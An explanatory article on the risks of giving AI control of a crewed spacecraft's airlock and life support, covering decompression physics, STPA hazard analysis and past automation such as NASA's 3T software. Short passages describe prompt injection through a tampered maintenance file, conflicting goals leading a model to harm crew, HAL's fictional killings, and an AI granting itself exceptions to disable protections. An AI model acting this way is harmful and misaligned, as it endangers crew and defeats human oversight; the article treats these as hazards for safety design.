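# Giving an AI control of a crewed spacecraft's airlock and life support

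## What does an airlock do, and how fast could it empty a ship?

A crewed spacecraft is sealed to hold breathable air in the vacuum of space. Its life-support system keeps the pressure steady, replaces the oxygen the crew use and removes the carbon dioxide they exhale. Its airlock, a small chamber with a hatch at each end, lets people in spacesuits go outside without emptying the cabin of air. Whoever controls these two systems can operate valves that open to space. Spaceflight engineers class loss of cabin air as a catastrophic hazard, meaning a condition that could kill or permanently disable crew or destroy the vehicle.

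Spacewalkers in Earth orbit rely on a ground team that can talk to them almost without delay, but a crew on the way to Mars won't have one. NASA's *EVA Airlocks and Alternative Ingress Egress Methods Document* (2018) raises the possibility that distant crews will need to automate many airlock functions to keep their workload manageable.

"Automation" and "artificial intelligence" (AI) each cover very different kinds of systems. Fixed automation follows rules written by an engineer, such as closing the vent valve if cabin pressure falls below a set value. Anyone can read the rule and check whether it is a good one. A trained controller is a program, usually a neural network, that acquired its settings from examples or from trial and error in a simulator. It turns sensor readings into valve positions by a rule that no engineer wrote. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind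 chatbots, that acts through tools. It reads data, messages and procedures, issues a command, reads the result and issues another, over many steps.

Fixed automation and a trained controller usually have a short list of possible outputs. An agent with access to a ship's general command system can combine commands in ways nobody planned, which is useful when a procedure breaks down but makes its behaviour hard to vouch for in advance. The hatches, pumps and valves still limit what any controller can do to the air.

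### The parts, and one trip outside

Quest, the American airlock on the International Space Station, has two compartments joined end to end by a bulkhead with a hatch, according to NASA's *Quest Airlock*. The larger one, the equipment lock, holds the suits and the gear for servicing them. Astronauts exit through the smaller one, the crew lock, which is the only part that goes to vacuum in an ordinary spacewalk. NASA gives the volume of the equipment lock as 25.7 cubic metres and that of the crew lock as 5.6. Designers keep the crew lock small because its air must be pumped out or lost each time it goes to vacuum.

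An airlock of this type has five parts that matter here:

- The inner hatch separates the lock from the cabin.
- The lock chamber holds the crew while the pressure changes.
- The outer hatch separates the lock from space.
- An equalisation valve lets air pass from one side of a closed hatch to the other until the pressures match.
- A depressurisation valve lets the lock's air out into space, and on some craft a pump first moves most of that air back into the cabin.

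Astronauts start preparing for a spacewalk from Quest hours before they open a hatch. Their suits run at a much lower pressure than the cabin, so they first breathe oxygen to clear their blood of nitrogen, which would otherwise form bubbles. One protocol takes 3 hours and 10 minutes. Two suited astronauts then wait in the crew lock behind the closed inner hatch while a 1.5-kilowatt pump runs for two 30-minute cycles and returns most of the air to the station. NASA puts the loss at about one pound of air, or 0.45 kilograms, each time the lock is used. The 5.6-cubic-metre chamber holds about 6.7 kilograms of air at sea-level pressure, so the pump saves more than nine-tenths of it. *International Space Station (ISS) Airlock Crewlock Depressurization Methods* (Williams, Leonard and colleagues, 2004) compared several ways of emptying the crew lock, some of which no crew had yet tried in orbit.

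Once the airlock is at vacuum, the crew open the outer hatch. NASA's *US EVA 22 Summary Timeline* (2013), the plan for a spacewalk that July, allots five minutes to the steps after depressurisation, ten to getting out and ten to setting up. It also has the crew verify certain inhibits before they leave. These are devices, such as a switch or a second valve in series, that block a dangerous function until somebody deliberately removes them. The work outside can take hours. NASA (2026) planned about six hours and 40 minutes for Chris Williams and Jessica Meir's spacewalk on 30 June.

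To come back inside, the astronauts close the outer hatch, let air back into the lock and open the inner hatch once the pressures match. NASA's *Vehicle Hatches* (2023) sets out the steps for opening a hatch on the station. A crew member looks through the window for hazards on the other side, opens the manual equalisation valve, confirms the pressure, engages a crank handle and turns it to free the latches. NASA requires at least two separate actions, in sequence, to unlatch any hatch. It also requires a pressure-difference reading that people on both sides can see.

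Crew members do most of that by hand, which limits what software could do on the station as built, since an AI cannot turn a crank that has no motor. The hazard arises on a ship designed with motors and electrically driven valves so that a computer can run the cycle.

An airlock's depressurisation valve has to open at the start of a spacewalk and stay shut at nearly all other times. Engineers call a function "must-work" if its absence is dangerous, such as letting air into the airlock for a returning crew with little oxygen left. They call it "must-not-work" if its unwanted activation is dangerous, such as letting air out while someone inside is not wearing a spacesuit. A controller that refuses every command would avoid letting air out by mistake, but it would also fail to let air in for the returning crew.

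Human crews have a good but imperfect record with these procedures. NASA's *Significant Incidents and Close Calls in Human Spaceflight* (2024) counts 481 spacewalks up to 30 August 2024. None killed anyone, but 97 had a significant incident or close call. In one entry, from January 2020, a strap got stuck in Quest's inner hatch during depressurisation.

### Why a hatch is hard to open at the wrong time

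Films tend to show an airlock accident as a door flying open. On most airlocks in use, air pressure makes that close to impossible.

Air pressure at sea level is about 101 kilopascals, so a one-square-metre hatch with air on one side and vacuum on the other carries a load of about 101 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes on Earth. If the hatch opens inward, towards the air, that load presses it against its frame, and anyone opening it has to pull against all of it.

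Quest's outer hatch is a circle 40 inches across with one side cut flat, so that it measures 36 inches the other way. Its area is about 0.77 square metres, so when the lock is at full pressure with vacuum outside, the air holds it shut with a force of about 78 kilonewtons. Someone pulling with 200 newtons, a firm tug, could open it only once the pressure difference had dropped below about 260 pascals, or about 0.26% of an atmosphere. A motor that pulled equally hard would be nearly 400 times too weak to open the hatch with the lock at full pressure. This guards against a mistaken command from either an astronaut or a language model, unless a designer fits a motor far stronger than the job needs.

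NASA describes the Space Shuttle airlock's inner hatch as opening into the cabin, so cabin air also held that hatch shut when the lock was at vacuum.

Cabin pressure pushes an outward-opening hatch off its frame. Only the latches hold it shut, so a command to release them is effectively a command to open the hatch. Designers have accepted this where people might need to escape quickly. NASA's *Worldwide Spacecraft Crew Hatch History* (2010) describes the outward-opening hatches on the two-man Gemini capsule, which explosive actuators could unlatch and throw open so that the ejection seats could fire. It also covers the explosive hatch on Gus Grissom's Mercury capsule, which blew off shortly after splashdown in 1961. Grissom got out, but the capsule sank. He reported that he had not pressed the plunger for firing the hatch, and investigators never determined the cause.

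Three astronauts died behind an inward-opening hatch in January 1967, when a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 capsule during a ground test. The fire raised the pressure inside, which held the hatch shut. NASA's hatch specialists therefore weigh escape on the launch pad against a tight seal in space when deciding which way a hatch should open. For spacewalks, they prefer hatches that open inward.

The airlock on the Kvant-2 module of Mir, the Soviet space station, had a one-metre hatch that opened outward, according to the spaceflight history site RussianSpaceWeb. On 17 July 1990 Anatoly Solovyov and Alexander Balandin left through it to repair loose insulation on the Soyuz capsule that was to take them home. Some air remained in the airlock when they released the hatch. According to the chronology Orbital Focus, that air forced the hatch back on its hinges and damaged it, and it would not close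 properly when the two men returned. They had to use another compartment of Kvant-2, behind an internal hatch, as a makeshift airlock. The Los Angeles Times (1990), citing Pravda, reported that they had nearly run out of oxygen. NASA classifies the incident as a procedural error.

Very little air is enough to do this. At one hundredth of an atmosphere, the air behind a one-metre hatch pushes on it with about 800 newtons, the weight of an 80-kilogram person, and the hatch is free to swing. An inward-opening hatch would have stayed shut until the crew had let out the last of the air.

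A ship is unlikely to lose its air through an outer hatch that opens inward, and more likely to lose it through a valve. At full cabin pressure, the force on a valve with a one-square-centimetre opening is only about 10 newtons, the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, so a small motor or two fingers can open it at any time. A vent valve is also meant to let air out, so a monitoring system may not register its opening as a fault.

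Cabin air can escape through the airlock even when both hatches are latched. If the equalisation valve in the inner hatch and the depressurisation valve to space are both open, air flows from the cabin through the airlock and out to space, at a rate set largely by the narrower valve. If the inner hatch is open, the depressurisation valve alone is enough to vent the cabin. An interlock, a mechanism that prevents an action unless stated conditions hold, can rule out these combinations, but only if its designers considered the valves as well as the hatches.

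### How fast the air leaves

Air escaping into vacuum speeds up as it nears the opening, reaching the local speed of sound at the narrowest point. Lowering the outside pressure further cannot make it pass through that point any faster, a condition engineers call choked flow. This happens once the outside pressure is below about 53 per cent of the inside pressure, so a leak into space is choked throughout.

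The rate follows from standard gas dynamics. Sound travels at 343 metres per second in a cabin at 20 °C. At the narrowest point of the opening, the air has expanded to 63.4 per cent of the cabin air's density and cooled, so sound travels through it at only 313 metres per second. The air flows through at that speed, so each square metre of opening passes 313 × 0.634, or about 199, cubic metres of cabin air per second, measured at the cabin's density at that moment.

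Let V be the cabin's volume in cubic metres and A the area of the opening in square metres. Let Cd be the discharge coefficient, a number no greater than 1 that allows for the way a jet narrows after a sharp edge. The cabin then loses a fraction 199 × Cd × A / V of its remaining air each second. A quantity that loses a fixed fraction of itself per second decays exponentially, so the pressure P at time t is

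P(t) = P0 exp(−t/T), with T = V / (199 × Cd × A),

where P0 is the starting pressure. T is the time in which the pressure drops to about 37 per cent of its starting value.

The table shows this for a cabin of 100 cubic metres, slightly more than the 90 cubic metres of Mir's core module, with Cd set to 1. A third of sea-level pressure is roughly the pressure on the summit of Everest. At 6.3 kilopascals, water boils at body temperature.

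| Opening | T | Pressure halves | Pressure falls to a third | Pressure reaches 6.3 kPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² (a hole 11 mm wide) | 84 min | 58 min | 92 min | 3 h 53 min |
| 100 cm² (a hole 11 cm wide) | 50 s | 35 s | 55 s | 2 min 20 s |
| 1 m² (an open hatch) | 0.5 s | 0.35 s | 0.55 s | 1.4 s |

The formula's assumptions can make its times too short or too long. A real sharp-edged hole passes less air than an ideal one, so with Cd at 0.6, the 84 minutes become 140. A long pipe or a filter slows the flow further. The derivation also assumes the cabin stays at 20 °C. That suits a slow leak, because the walls keep the air warm, but in a fast leak the remaining air cools and its pressure drops sooner. With no heat from the walls, the pressure halves in 0.52 T rather than 0.69 T. Finally, the derivation assumes that air can reach the opening freely from all parts of the cabin. This is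 doubtful for a hole as large as a hatch, so the last row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Finally, it assumes that nothing refills the cabin. A one-square-centimetre hole at first leaks about 24 grams of the cabin's 120 kilograms of air a second, or 86 kilograms an hour. A ship would need a very large reserve to replace air at that rate for long.

T is proportional to volume, so a crew has more time in a larger ship. The whole Mir complex, at 372 cubic metres, would have taken almost four times as long to empty as the cabin in the table. The Apollo lunar module had a habitable volume of only about 4.5 cubic metres, so a one-square-centimetre hole would give a T of under four minutes.

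### What vacuum does to a person

"Time of useful consciousness" is aviation doctors' term for how long a person who has lost pressure or oxygen can still act deliberately, such as by closing a valve. In vacuum it is about ten seconds, because oxygen leaves the blood through the lungs and the person loses consciousness when the depleted blood reaches the brain.

Most of the evidence comes from animals. Bancroft and Dunn (1965), in *Experimental Animal Decompressions to a Near-vacuum Environment*, recorded consciousness, collapse and survival in dogs at the US Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine. *Physiological Responses to Near-Vacuum* (1966) covers dogs and chimpanzees that went from 180 millimetres of mercury, about a quarter of sea-level pressure, to less than 2 in roughly one second. The animals usually lost consciousness within 9 to 12 seconds. They then had spasms and brief seizures,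 swelled grossly as water in their tissues turned to vapour (ebullism), and stopped breathing. Every dog that spent less than 120 seconds at that pressure survived.

Scientific American's *Survival in Space Unprotected Is Possible* reports that dogs often died after more than two minutes in a near-vacuum, and that nobody could revive an animal whose heart had stopped. Some chimpanzees survived up to three and a half minutes with no apparent mental damage, but one showed lasting changes in behaviour after three minutes and another died.

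It is uncertain how far these results apply to people. *Human Exposure To Vacuum*, on the blog Oikofuge, points out that it is hard to tell when an animal loses useful consciousness, since a dog that is still awake may have been unable to act purposefully for some seconds. The animals in the 1966 paper also started at a low pressure. A sudden drop from a full atmosphere is more violent, and faster decompression caused worse injuries. Human evidence is scarce. The best-known survivor is Jim LeBlanc, a suit technician whose 1966 vacuum-chamber accident is described in The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series. Still, the animal figures give a fair working estimate that a person would have around ten seconds to help themselves and that others would have perhaps two minutes to help them.

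With the hatch-sized hole in the table, the ten seconds start almost at once, and the crew can reach a valve only if it is within arm's reach. With a hole of 100 square centimetres, the air becomes as thin as on Everest in under a minute, and an unacclimatised person without extra oxygen can then think clearly for a few minutes at most. With a hole of one square centimetre, the air takes more than an hour to thin that much, which is enough time to find the leak or close a hatch between it and the crew.

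### Soyuz 11

One crew has died because their spacecraft lost its air. In June 1971 Georgy Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev flew Soyuz 11 to Salyut 1, the first space station, and lived aboard it for about three weeks. They had no pressure suits for the trip home.

Before they left, the crew worried about the hatch between the descent capsule and the neighbouring module. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a "hatch open" light stayed on after they closed it. This could have meant a breach in the capsule's seal. Volkov pressed the ground for a solution. On mission control's advice, the crew opened the hatch and closed it again, but the light stayed on.

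The air escaped through a valve instead. After undocking, the crew fired the explosive bolts that separated the capsule from the rest of the spacecraft, and the shock knocked the valve open about 100 miles above the Earth. According to NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age*, Patsayev tried to close the valve by hand and failed. All three men were dead when the capsule landed.

No computer opened that valve, but the rest of the accident fits the physics closely. A small cabin lost its air through a modest opening, too fast for a man who knew what was wrong to fix it. Soviet engineers made two changes afterwards. Astronomy's *Remembering the crew of Soyuz 11* (2021) reports that later Soyuz capsules carried sturdier valves with quick-acting chokes to plug a leak, and that their crews have worn pressure suits for launch and landing ever since. A suit protects its wearer whether a jolt or a command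 opened the valve, but crews spend most of a mission in ordinary clothes.

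## In what ways could an AI in charge of the airlock kill someone?

An AI could kill a crew who aren't wearing pressure suits by opening a valve like the one that opened on Soyuz 11. It could also kill an astronaut outside the ship by leaving a valve or hatch shut. Anyone checking the AI for dangerous behavior therefore has to look for commands it fails to give as well as harmful commands it gives.

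Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is built for that search. Older methods mostly look for parts that could break. STPA looks at what controls a system, which commands each controller can give and what information it gets back, so it can also find accidents in which every part works as designed. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, maps the controllers, looks for unsafe commands and then works out what could cause each one. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. Three hazards cover most of what can go wrong around an airlock:

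- Someone without a sealed suit is in a compartment whose pressure drops too low to survive.
- Someone in a suit cannot get back to breathable air before the suit's supply runs out.
- Someone is in a cabin full of toxic air and can neither clean it nor leave.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

A controller can give a command when it should not, or fail to give one that somebody needs. It can give the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the command lasts, such as keeping a valve open, the controller can also stop it too soon or hold it too long. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products built on machine learning, uses a six-item checklist that covers much the same errors in narrower categories.

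Few commands are dangerous in every situation, because engineers would leave such a command out of the design. The analyst therefore has to state the context that makes each command deadly, as the table does for three airlock commands.

| Command | Given when it should not be | Not given when needed | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the depressurisation valve | Someone in the lock has no sealed suit, or the inner hatch is open and the cabin empties too | A spacewalker outside is unconscious and a suited rescuer is waiting in the lock | The crew still have too much nitrogen in their blood, and it forms bubbles | The valve stays open after the crew return, so the lock cannot refill |
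| Open the outer hatch | The lock holds air and someone in it has no sealed suit | An astronaut outside is running out of oxygen | Some air remains behind an outward-opening hatch, which flies open as on Mir | The motor stops part-way and leaves a gap too narrow for a suit |
| Repressurise the lock | An astronaut is still outside, and the air pins an inward-opening hatch shut | A returning astronaut has a leaking suit | Filling starts before the outer hatch has sealed, so the ship's air escapes through the lock | Filling stops at a pressure too low to breathe, and cabin air still pins the inner hatch shut |

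An AI could shut an astronaut out by letting air into the lock. A pressure difference of about 260 pascals is enough to hold a hatch like Quest's shut against a firm pull. An equalisation valve with an opening of ten square centimetres would raise the pressure in a lock of Quest's size by that much in about a tenth of a second. The astronaut would have to wait outside until someone vented the lock again. If a valve of the same size opened to space from a lock full of air, the pressure inside would drop to a third of sea-level pressure in about half a minute.

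Good hardware makes some of these commands very unlikely to kill anyone. An outer hatch that opens inward, for instance, would stay shut while the airlock was full of air. Leveson and Thomas still keep such commands on the list, because a safeguard can fail or be inadequate, and because a controller shouldn't send the command even if something else would block it.

The same four categories apply to life support. Tobias and McMillan's *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (2023) describes what NASA's Orion capsule does if its cabin leaks. Orion feeds in gas for up to an hour to hold the pressure at about 55 kilopascals while the crew put on their suits, then stops the feed and lets the cabin go to vacuum. A controller that stopped the feed too early would kill anyone who had not yet sealed their suit. One that never started the feed would leave the crew very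 little time, since a pressure drop that would take 6.5 hours on the International Space Station would take less than ten minutes on Orion.

### What could cause an unsafe command

An AI in charge of the airlock could kill someone by acting on a false reading, as the space station's own software has already done without an AI. *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations* (Chen, Walker and Williams, 2025) describes a false depressurisation alarm that went off while the airlock was isolated at about 70 kilopascals for spacewalk preparations. Following its rules, the emergency software equalised the airlock with the rest of the station so that the crew could get out. The rush of air stirred up dust, which set off the smoke detectors and caused a false fire alarm. If an AI gave the same command with the outer hatch open, the cabin's air would escape through the airlock.

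**The AI could be wrong about who is where.** An AI agent builds much of its internal picture of the system, which STPA calls its process model, from text it has read. If it has read a log entry that the lock is empty, it may still rely on that entry ten minutes later, after someone has gone in to fetch a tool, and open the depressurisation valve. If it believes that both spacewalkers are inside when one is still out, it may repressurise the lock and pin the hatch shut. Sometimes the information it needs does not exist, for instance because the ship has no sensor to detect whether a suit is sealed.

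Leveson and Thomas also warn about controllers that assume their earlier commands worked. An AI might order the outer hatch to close, receive no confirmation and start filling the lock anyway.

**The AI could misread an ambiguous order.** "Vent the lock" could mean blowing fresh air through it or emptying it into space. A human colleague would probably know which was meant from the situation, or would ask. A language model might do the same, but its designers cannot count on it.

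An AI agent receives its orders as text, the same form as the logs, manuals and messages it reads. In a prompt injection, someone places text in that material to change what the agent does. For example, a supplier's maintenance file might contain an instruction to open the depressurisation valve for ten minutes to dry out a sensor. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA, a hazard analysis method, to AI tools that carry out safety analyses, and treats the language model as one of the controllers. It identifies a tampered system description as a hazard because it could steer the model's analysis. Those tools only produce documents, but an agent misled in the same way could operate a valve.

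**Conflicting goals.** An AI told to save air has a reason to delay using the airlock, since each use loses some. The delay would usually be harmless, but it could kill someone waiting outside in a damaged suit. A conflict between goals might also lead a model to harm someone knowingly, a possibility researchers have examined in simulated tests.

**Faults.** A computer fault could send any command in the table or stop one from arriving. A correct command can also fail at the valve. In *Space Station Module Depressurization Using the Vent/Relief Valve*, Barker (1998) modelled how American station modules empty into space and found that ice could build up on the valve's screen. Air can also leak out without a command, and the astronaut Robert Thirsk names a failed vent valve or seal as a possible source in *Crew response to rapid station depressurization* (2015).

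**Malicious orders from someone with authority.** Suppose a commander with valid credentials tells the AI to empty a module where a colleague is asleep. The sensors are right, the order is clear and the software has no fault. Unless something else blocks the valve, the sleeper survives only if the AI refuses. STPA does not assume that a controller should always obey the one above it. Pilots, for example, can disobey air traffic control when safety requires it. But an AI that can refuse orders could also refuse a legitimate one by mistake.

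These causes are harder to pin down for an AI than for fixed automation, whose rules an engineer can read. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and error, notes that the method's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network. The table of unsafe commands avoids this problem because it depends on the hatches, the valves and the people, so it would be the same for a human operator. An engineer can therefore design a barrier against venting an occupied lock without knowing every reason an AI might try it.

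### Why "never vent" is not a safe rule

The simplest such barrier would be a rule that the AI must never let air out, but then no crew could go on a spacewalk through an airlock that the AI controls.

A narrower rule against lowering the pressure around anyone who is not in a sealed suit would also fail, because it would block one of NASA's preparation protocols. Astronauts following that protocol breathe oxygen through masks for 40 minutes, then the pressure around them drops to about 70 kilopascals over another 20 minutes, and they put on their suits afterwards. To allow this, the rule would need a pressure limit and a way to check that the masks were supplying oxygen.

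Fire is another possible reason to vent, but practice differs between spacecraft. On the space station, the automatic response shuts off ventilation and stops the oxygen supply. If the crew cannot put the fire out by cutting power to the equipment and using extinguishers, they power down the module and leave it. Neither Tobias and McMillan nor Chen and colleagues list venting as a step. After a fire, the crew would keep a badly contaminated module closed off for days and filter its air.

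In Popular Science's *ISS Learns from Mir's Flame-Up* (2003), station engineer Steven Blaha described venting as the last resort for removing toxic gas after an ammonia leak, once alarms, closed hatches and air scrubbing had failed. Tobias and McMillan's account, written 20 years later, is the better guide to current practice. In it, the crew members put on masks, retreat and seal off the American part of the station. Tobias and McMillan expect the crew to lose access to that part because the station can't remove enough ammonia from the air.

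Smaller craft have no clean module to retreat to. If an Orion crew put out a fire and the filter cannot clean the air well enough, they put on their suits. They can fly home in them, but the preferred option is to vent the cabin to vacuum and refill it. The Soyuz capsule has no fire extinguishers, so its crew close their helmets and let out the air to starve the fire, as the astronaut Tim Peake explains in FIA's *How does the International Space Station deal with fire safety?*

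On Orion, the same command could kill the crew at one moment and clear their air an hour later, depending on whether everyone has sealed their suits. A controller that cannot establish this cannot tell whether the command would kill them.

### When refusing is the danger

In the best-known fictional case of a computer in charge of an airlock, the computer refuses to let an astronaut back in. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a ship on its way to Jupiter. After HAL kills the astronaut Frank Poole outside the ship, Dave Bowman goes out in a pod to recover the body. While he is away, HAL shuts down the life support of three hibernating crew members, and it then refuses to open the pod bay doors for Bowman. He has left his helmet behind, but he survives by crossing a short stretch of vacuum into an emergency airlock that he can work by hand.

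In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, unlike in the film, HAL opens the airlock doors and lets out the ship's air. A ban on venting would have saved the novel's hibernating crew but would not have saved anyone in the film. Clarke attributes HAL's behaviour to conflicting goals, because HAL is supposed to inform the crew truthfully but has orders to hide the mission's purpose from them. Both versions describe physically plausible ways for a controller to kill, though neither is evidence about how real AI systems behave.

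STPA turns each unsafe command into a requirement by reversing it. The controller must not open the depressurisation valve while someone in the lock has no sealed suit or oxygen mask (a must-not-work requirement), and it must repressurise the lock for a returning astronaut whose suit is leaking (a must-work requirement). Measures that strengthen one tend to weaken the other.

Suppose that a spacecraft's vent valves fail independently, and that each has a one-in-1,000 chance of opening when it should stay shut and the same chance of sticking shut when it should open. With two valves in series, air escapes by mistake only if both open, a one-in-a-million chance. But either valve can now block a venting that the crew need, so the chance of that failure rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 500. Adding a second pair in parallel lowers it to about one in 250,000, while raising the chance of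 accidental venting only to about one in 500,000. Four valves therefore make both failures unlikely, though they add mass and complexity. These figures no longer hold if one AI commands all four valves, because a single mistaken belief could lead it to open them all or keep them all shut.

The space station's engineers have faced the same conflict. Chen and colleagues report that the station originally responded to a depressurisation by cutting power to the units that control cabin pressure, so that they could not vent air overboard. This also switched off the station's most accurate pressure sensors just when the crew needed them. Engineers changed the software to turn the units off and then back on.

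The station's automatic fire response ran at least 20 times in six years, always for a false alarm. Crews now disable smoke detectors during dusty work and rely mainly on their own senses, which reduces false alarms but makes crews more likely to miss a real fire.

Closing a hatch to contain a leak can save the ship but trap someone on the wrong side. Station crews never close a hatch between themselves and the vehicle that will take them home, because the hatch could jam or the pressure difference could hold it shut. An AI that closed hatches remotely would have to follow the same rule for every person aboard, so it would need to know where everyone is.

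Delaying an airlock operation to check for safety is also more dangerous in some situations than in others. Spending two extra minutes confirming that both suits are sealed only slightly delays a routine spacewalk, but a delay that long could kill an astronaut who has come back with a torn suit and is waiting for air.

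## What have computers already been allowed to control on crewed spacecraft?

Software on the International Space Station follows fixed rules to control valves that open to space, while the crew work the hatches by hand. NASA has also tried more capable programs, which plan ahead and choose among procedures. One managed the air for a crew in a sealed chamber on the ground. Others have run simulated habitats or operated less critical equipment in orbit.

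### Cabin air on the space station

In the American part of the station, a unit called the pressure control assembly regulates the cabin air. *Design and Performance of the Space Station Pressure Control Assembly* (Moore, 1996) describes plans for three, including one in the airlock. Each can measure the pressure, add nitrogen or oxygen, and vent cabin air to space. According to Chen and colleagues, the station keeps its pressure between 96.5 and 102.7 kilopascals.

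Cabin air leaves through a vent and relief valve. *Control of Cabin Pressure Venting and Emergency Relief* (1998) lists the valve's features, including electronic control of the flow, more than one part that can close it, and manual operation. A computer can therefore let air out without an astronaut touching the valve.

If the station leaks air, the software and the crew share the response. The software sounds the alarm once the pressure has dropped by a set amount and is falling faster than a set rate, then acts without waiting for approval.

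| Task | Software | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the leak | Closes the valves that lead to space | Close hatches by hand to isolate the leaking module |
| Find the leak | Turns off the fans, whose draught and noise would mask it, and switches on airflow sensors | Hold a flexible screen across a hatchway to see which way the air flows, and feel how hard an unlatched hatch is to move |
| Measure the leak | Stops automatic gas feeds and calculates the time left | Read a hand-held gauge, close the manual gas valves and keep track of the time left |
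| Protect equipment | Powers down units that low pressure could damage | No action needed |
| Give up the search | Displays the time left | Retreat to a safe place when ten minutes remain |

The time left, or "reserve time", is how long the pressure will take to reach 490 millimetres of mercury, about 65 kilopascals. Below that, critical equipment stops working and the crew risk running short of oxygen. The station's computers calculate it from the current pressure P and the rate dP/dt at which the pressure is changing:

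reserve time = P × ln(490/P) / (dP/dt)

P is in millimetres of mercury and the time is in minutes. The formula assumes that the pressure in a leaking cabin decays exponentially, and gives the time it takes to reach 490. NASA counts a leak as rapid if the pressure falls by at least 0.87 millimetres of mercury a minute. A leak that starts at that rate from sea-level pressure leaves the crew 6 hours and 23 minutes. In 2011 the station held 899 cubic metres of air, and an ideal hole of about 0.9 square centimetres would have leaked that fast. A hole of 33 square centimetres would have left the crew ten minutes.

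Astronauts learn a formula for working out the reserve time with a watch and a pressure gauge in case they can't reach a computer. They can also use it to check the computer's answer. They could check a neural network's output this way only if its designers also supplied a similar formula.

Most of the automatic actions do little harm if the alarm is false. If the software closes a vent valve unnecessarily, the crew can reopen it. Equalising the airlock with the cabin, as the software did during one false alarm, is riskier because it opens a path for air. But the software can't trap anyone behind a hatch, because it can't move hatches.

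Engineers can also build valves that a computer cannot operate. Aurora (2025) describes pressure-relief and equalisation valves that it built for a module of Gateway, NASA's planned station in lunar orbit. The valves are purely mechanical and need no flight software or electrical power. Aurora says it chose this design to resist radiation, but it would also prevent an AI from opening the valves.

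According to Jones (2019), in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, NASA originally expected the space station's life support to have supervisory control, in which a central computer adjusts the settings of all the separate controllers. Designers found this infeasible in the early 1990s, and in 2019 the station still relied on simple controllers for its individual machines. NASA had also dropped a requirement for the water recycler to detect and isolate its own faults, because it was too hard to implement.

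Jones attributes much of this to carmakers' greater experience. They have refined their automation over decades and about a billion vehicles, while NASA has operated one such life-support system. He also cites a 2003 paper in which he and Boulanger argued that simple controls were adequate and that advanced ones added complexity without clearly improving reliability. Simple control is also easier because the cabin's large volume of air changes slowly, which gives people time to respond.

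### Ninety-one days with 3T

NASA gave AI software a large part in managing a crew's air in the 1990s. In *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project*, Packham describes four tests between 1995 and 1997 in which people lived in closed chambers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. In the first, one man spent 15 days in an airlock connected to a chamber full of wheat, which absorbed his carbon dioxide and gave him oxygen. In that test, the software only monitored the wheat's environment and issued warnings.

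The software had more to do in 1997, when Packham and three others stayed inside for 91 days. Machines recycled enough air for three people, and wheat in a separate chamber recycled enough for the fourth. The software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew's quarters, the wheat chamber, an airlock and several pressurised tanks. It also scheduled planting, harvesting and the burning of solid waste, which used up oxygen. Schreckenghost, Edeen and colleagues (1998) report in *Intelligent Control of Product Gas Transfer for Air Revitalization* that the software managed the limited oxygen and chose between ways of controlling the system.

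The software was called 3T, for "three tier". The bottom tier reads sensors and operates individual pumps and valves. The middle tier picks a procedure from a library that suits the situation and runs it step by step. The top tier, a planner, decides which tasks to do and when. If a valve doesn't move, the bottom tier reports the failure and the middle tier tries another procedure. If no alternatives are left, the middle tier puts the equipment into a safe state, and the planner makes a new plan around the fault.

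The 3T software could make routine transfers of gas without needing a person to approve each one. Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues (1998), in *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats*, write that it handled normal operation and expected faults on its own, and that the crew stepped in only when something exceptional or new happened. Thronesbery and Schreckenghost (1998), in *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software*, call this "management by exception". Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian (2001), in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*, report that the software ran continuously for 73 days with minimal human intervention.

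3T was less independent than that figure suggests. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) explains that staff still watched these early tests in three eight-hour shifts, because other equipment needed them, and "never had to relinquish total control to the software". The test took place in Houston, with breathable air outside the chamber, so no valve could have vented the crew's air into a vacuum.

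People did sometimes have to intervene. *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) reports computer failures, network problems and faulty sensor data, both in the 91-day test and in later work on water recycling. Engineers were also surprised when microbes clogged a water processor and when wheat died because nutrients leached away. Any of these problems could have left 3T without the readings or equipment it needed, even if the software made no bad decisions.

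### What happened when the staff went home

The same group later built a version of 3T that ran unattended, although it controlled a water recycler instead of an air system. The test began in January 2001, restarted in March and ran until April 2002. The recycler had about 200 sensors and actuators. Bonasso and colleagues say the software ran unattended for 6,684 of the test's 6,768 hours, or 98.75 per cent.

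The staff gave up control gradually. An early power-supply fault had made the manager unwilling to leave the software alone overnight. When the full system started up, she kept someone on site at night and at weekends for the first two weeks, then let the system run fully unattended after about a month. A control engineer still checked in remotely every six hours.

The way 3T checked its commands would matter a great deal on an airlock. When it ordered a valve to turn, it counted the step as done only once the sensors showed the valve in the right position. This avoids wrongly assuming that an earlier command worked, but it depends on having the right sensor. Bonasso and colleagues describe a typical design meeting in which the manager chose cheap pumps that gave no feedback on their speed. The software would have to infer from the pressure in the tubes whether a pump had responded, which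 would take three to five minutes. A water recycler can tolerate that delay, but the pressure in a 100-cubic-metre cabin with a 100-square-centimetre hole would fall to 6.3 kilopascals in under two and a half minutes, before the software could determine whether its command had worked.

The engineers also had to let people switch off an automatic shutdown. Staff sometimes cleared clogged tubes by hand, which lowered the pressure and triggered it. The team added a setting that kept the warning but disabled the shutdown, and the setting expired after 20 minutes in case someone forgot to cancel it. An airlock would need similar exceptions for maintenance, and an AI that could grant them to itself could disable a protection without operating a valve.

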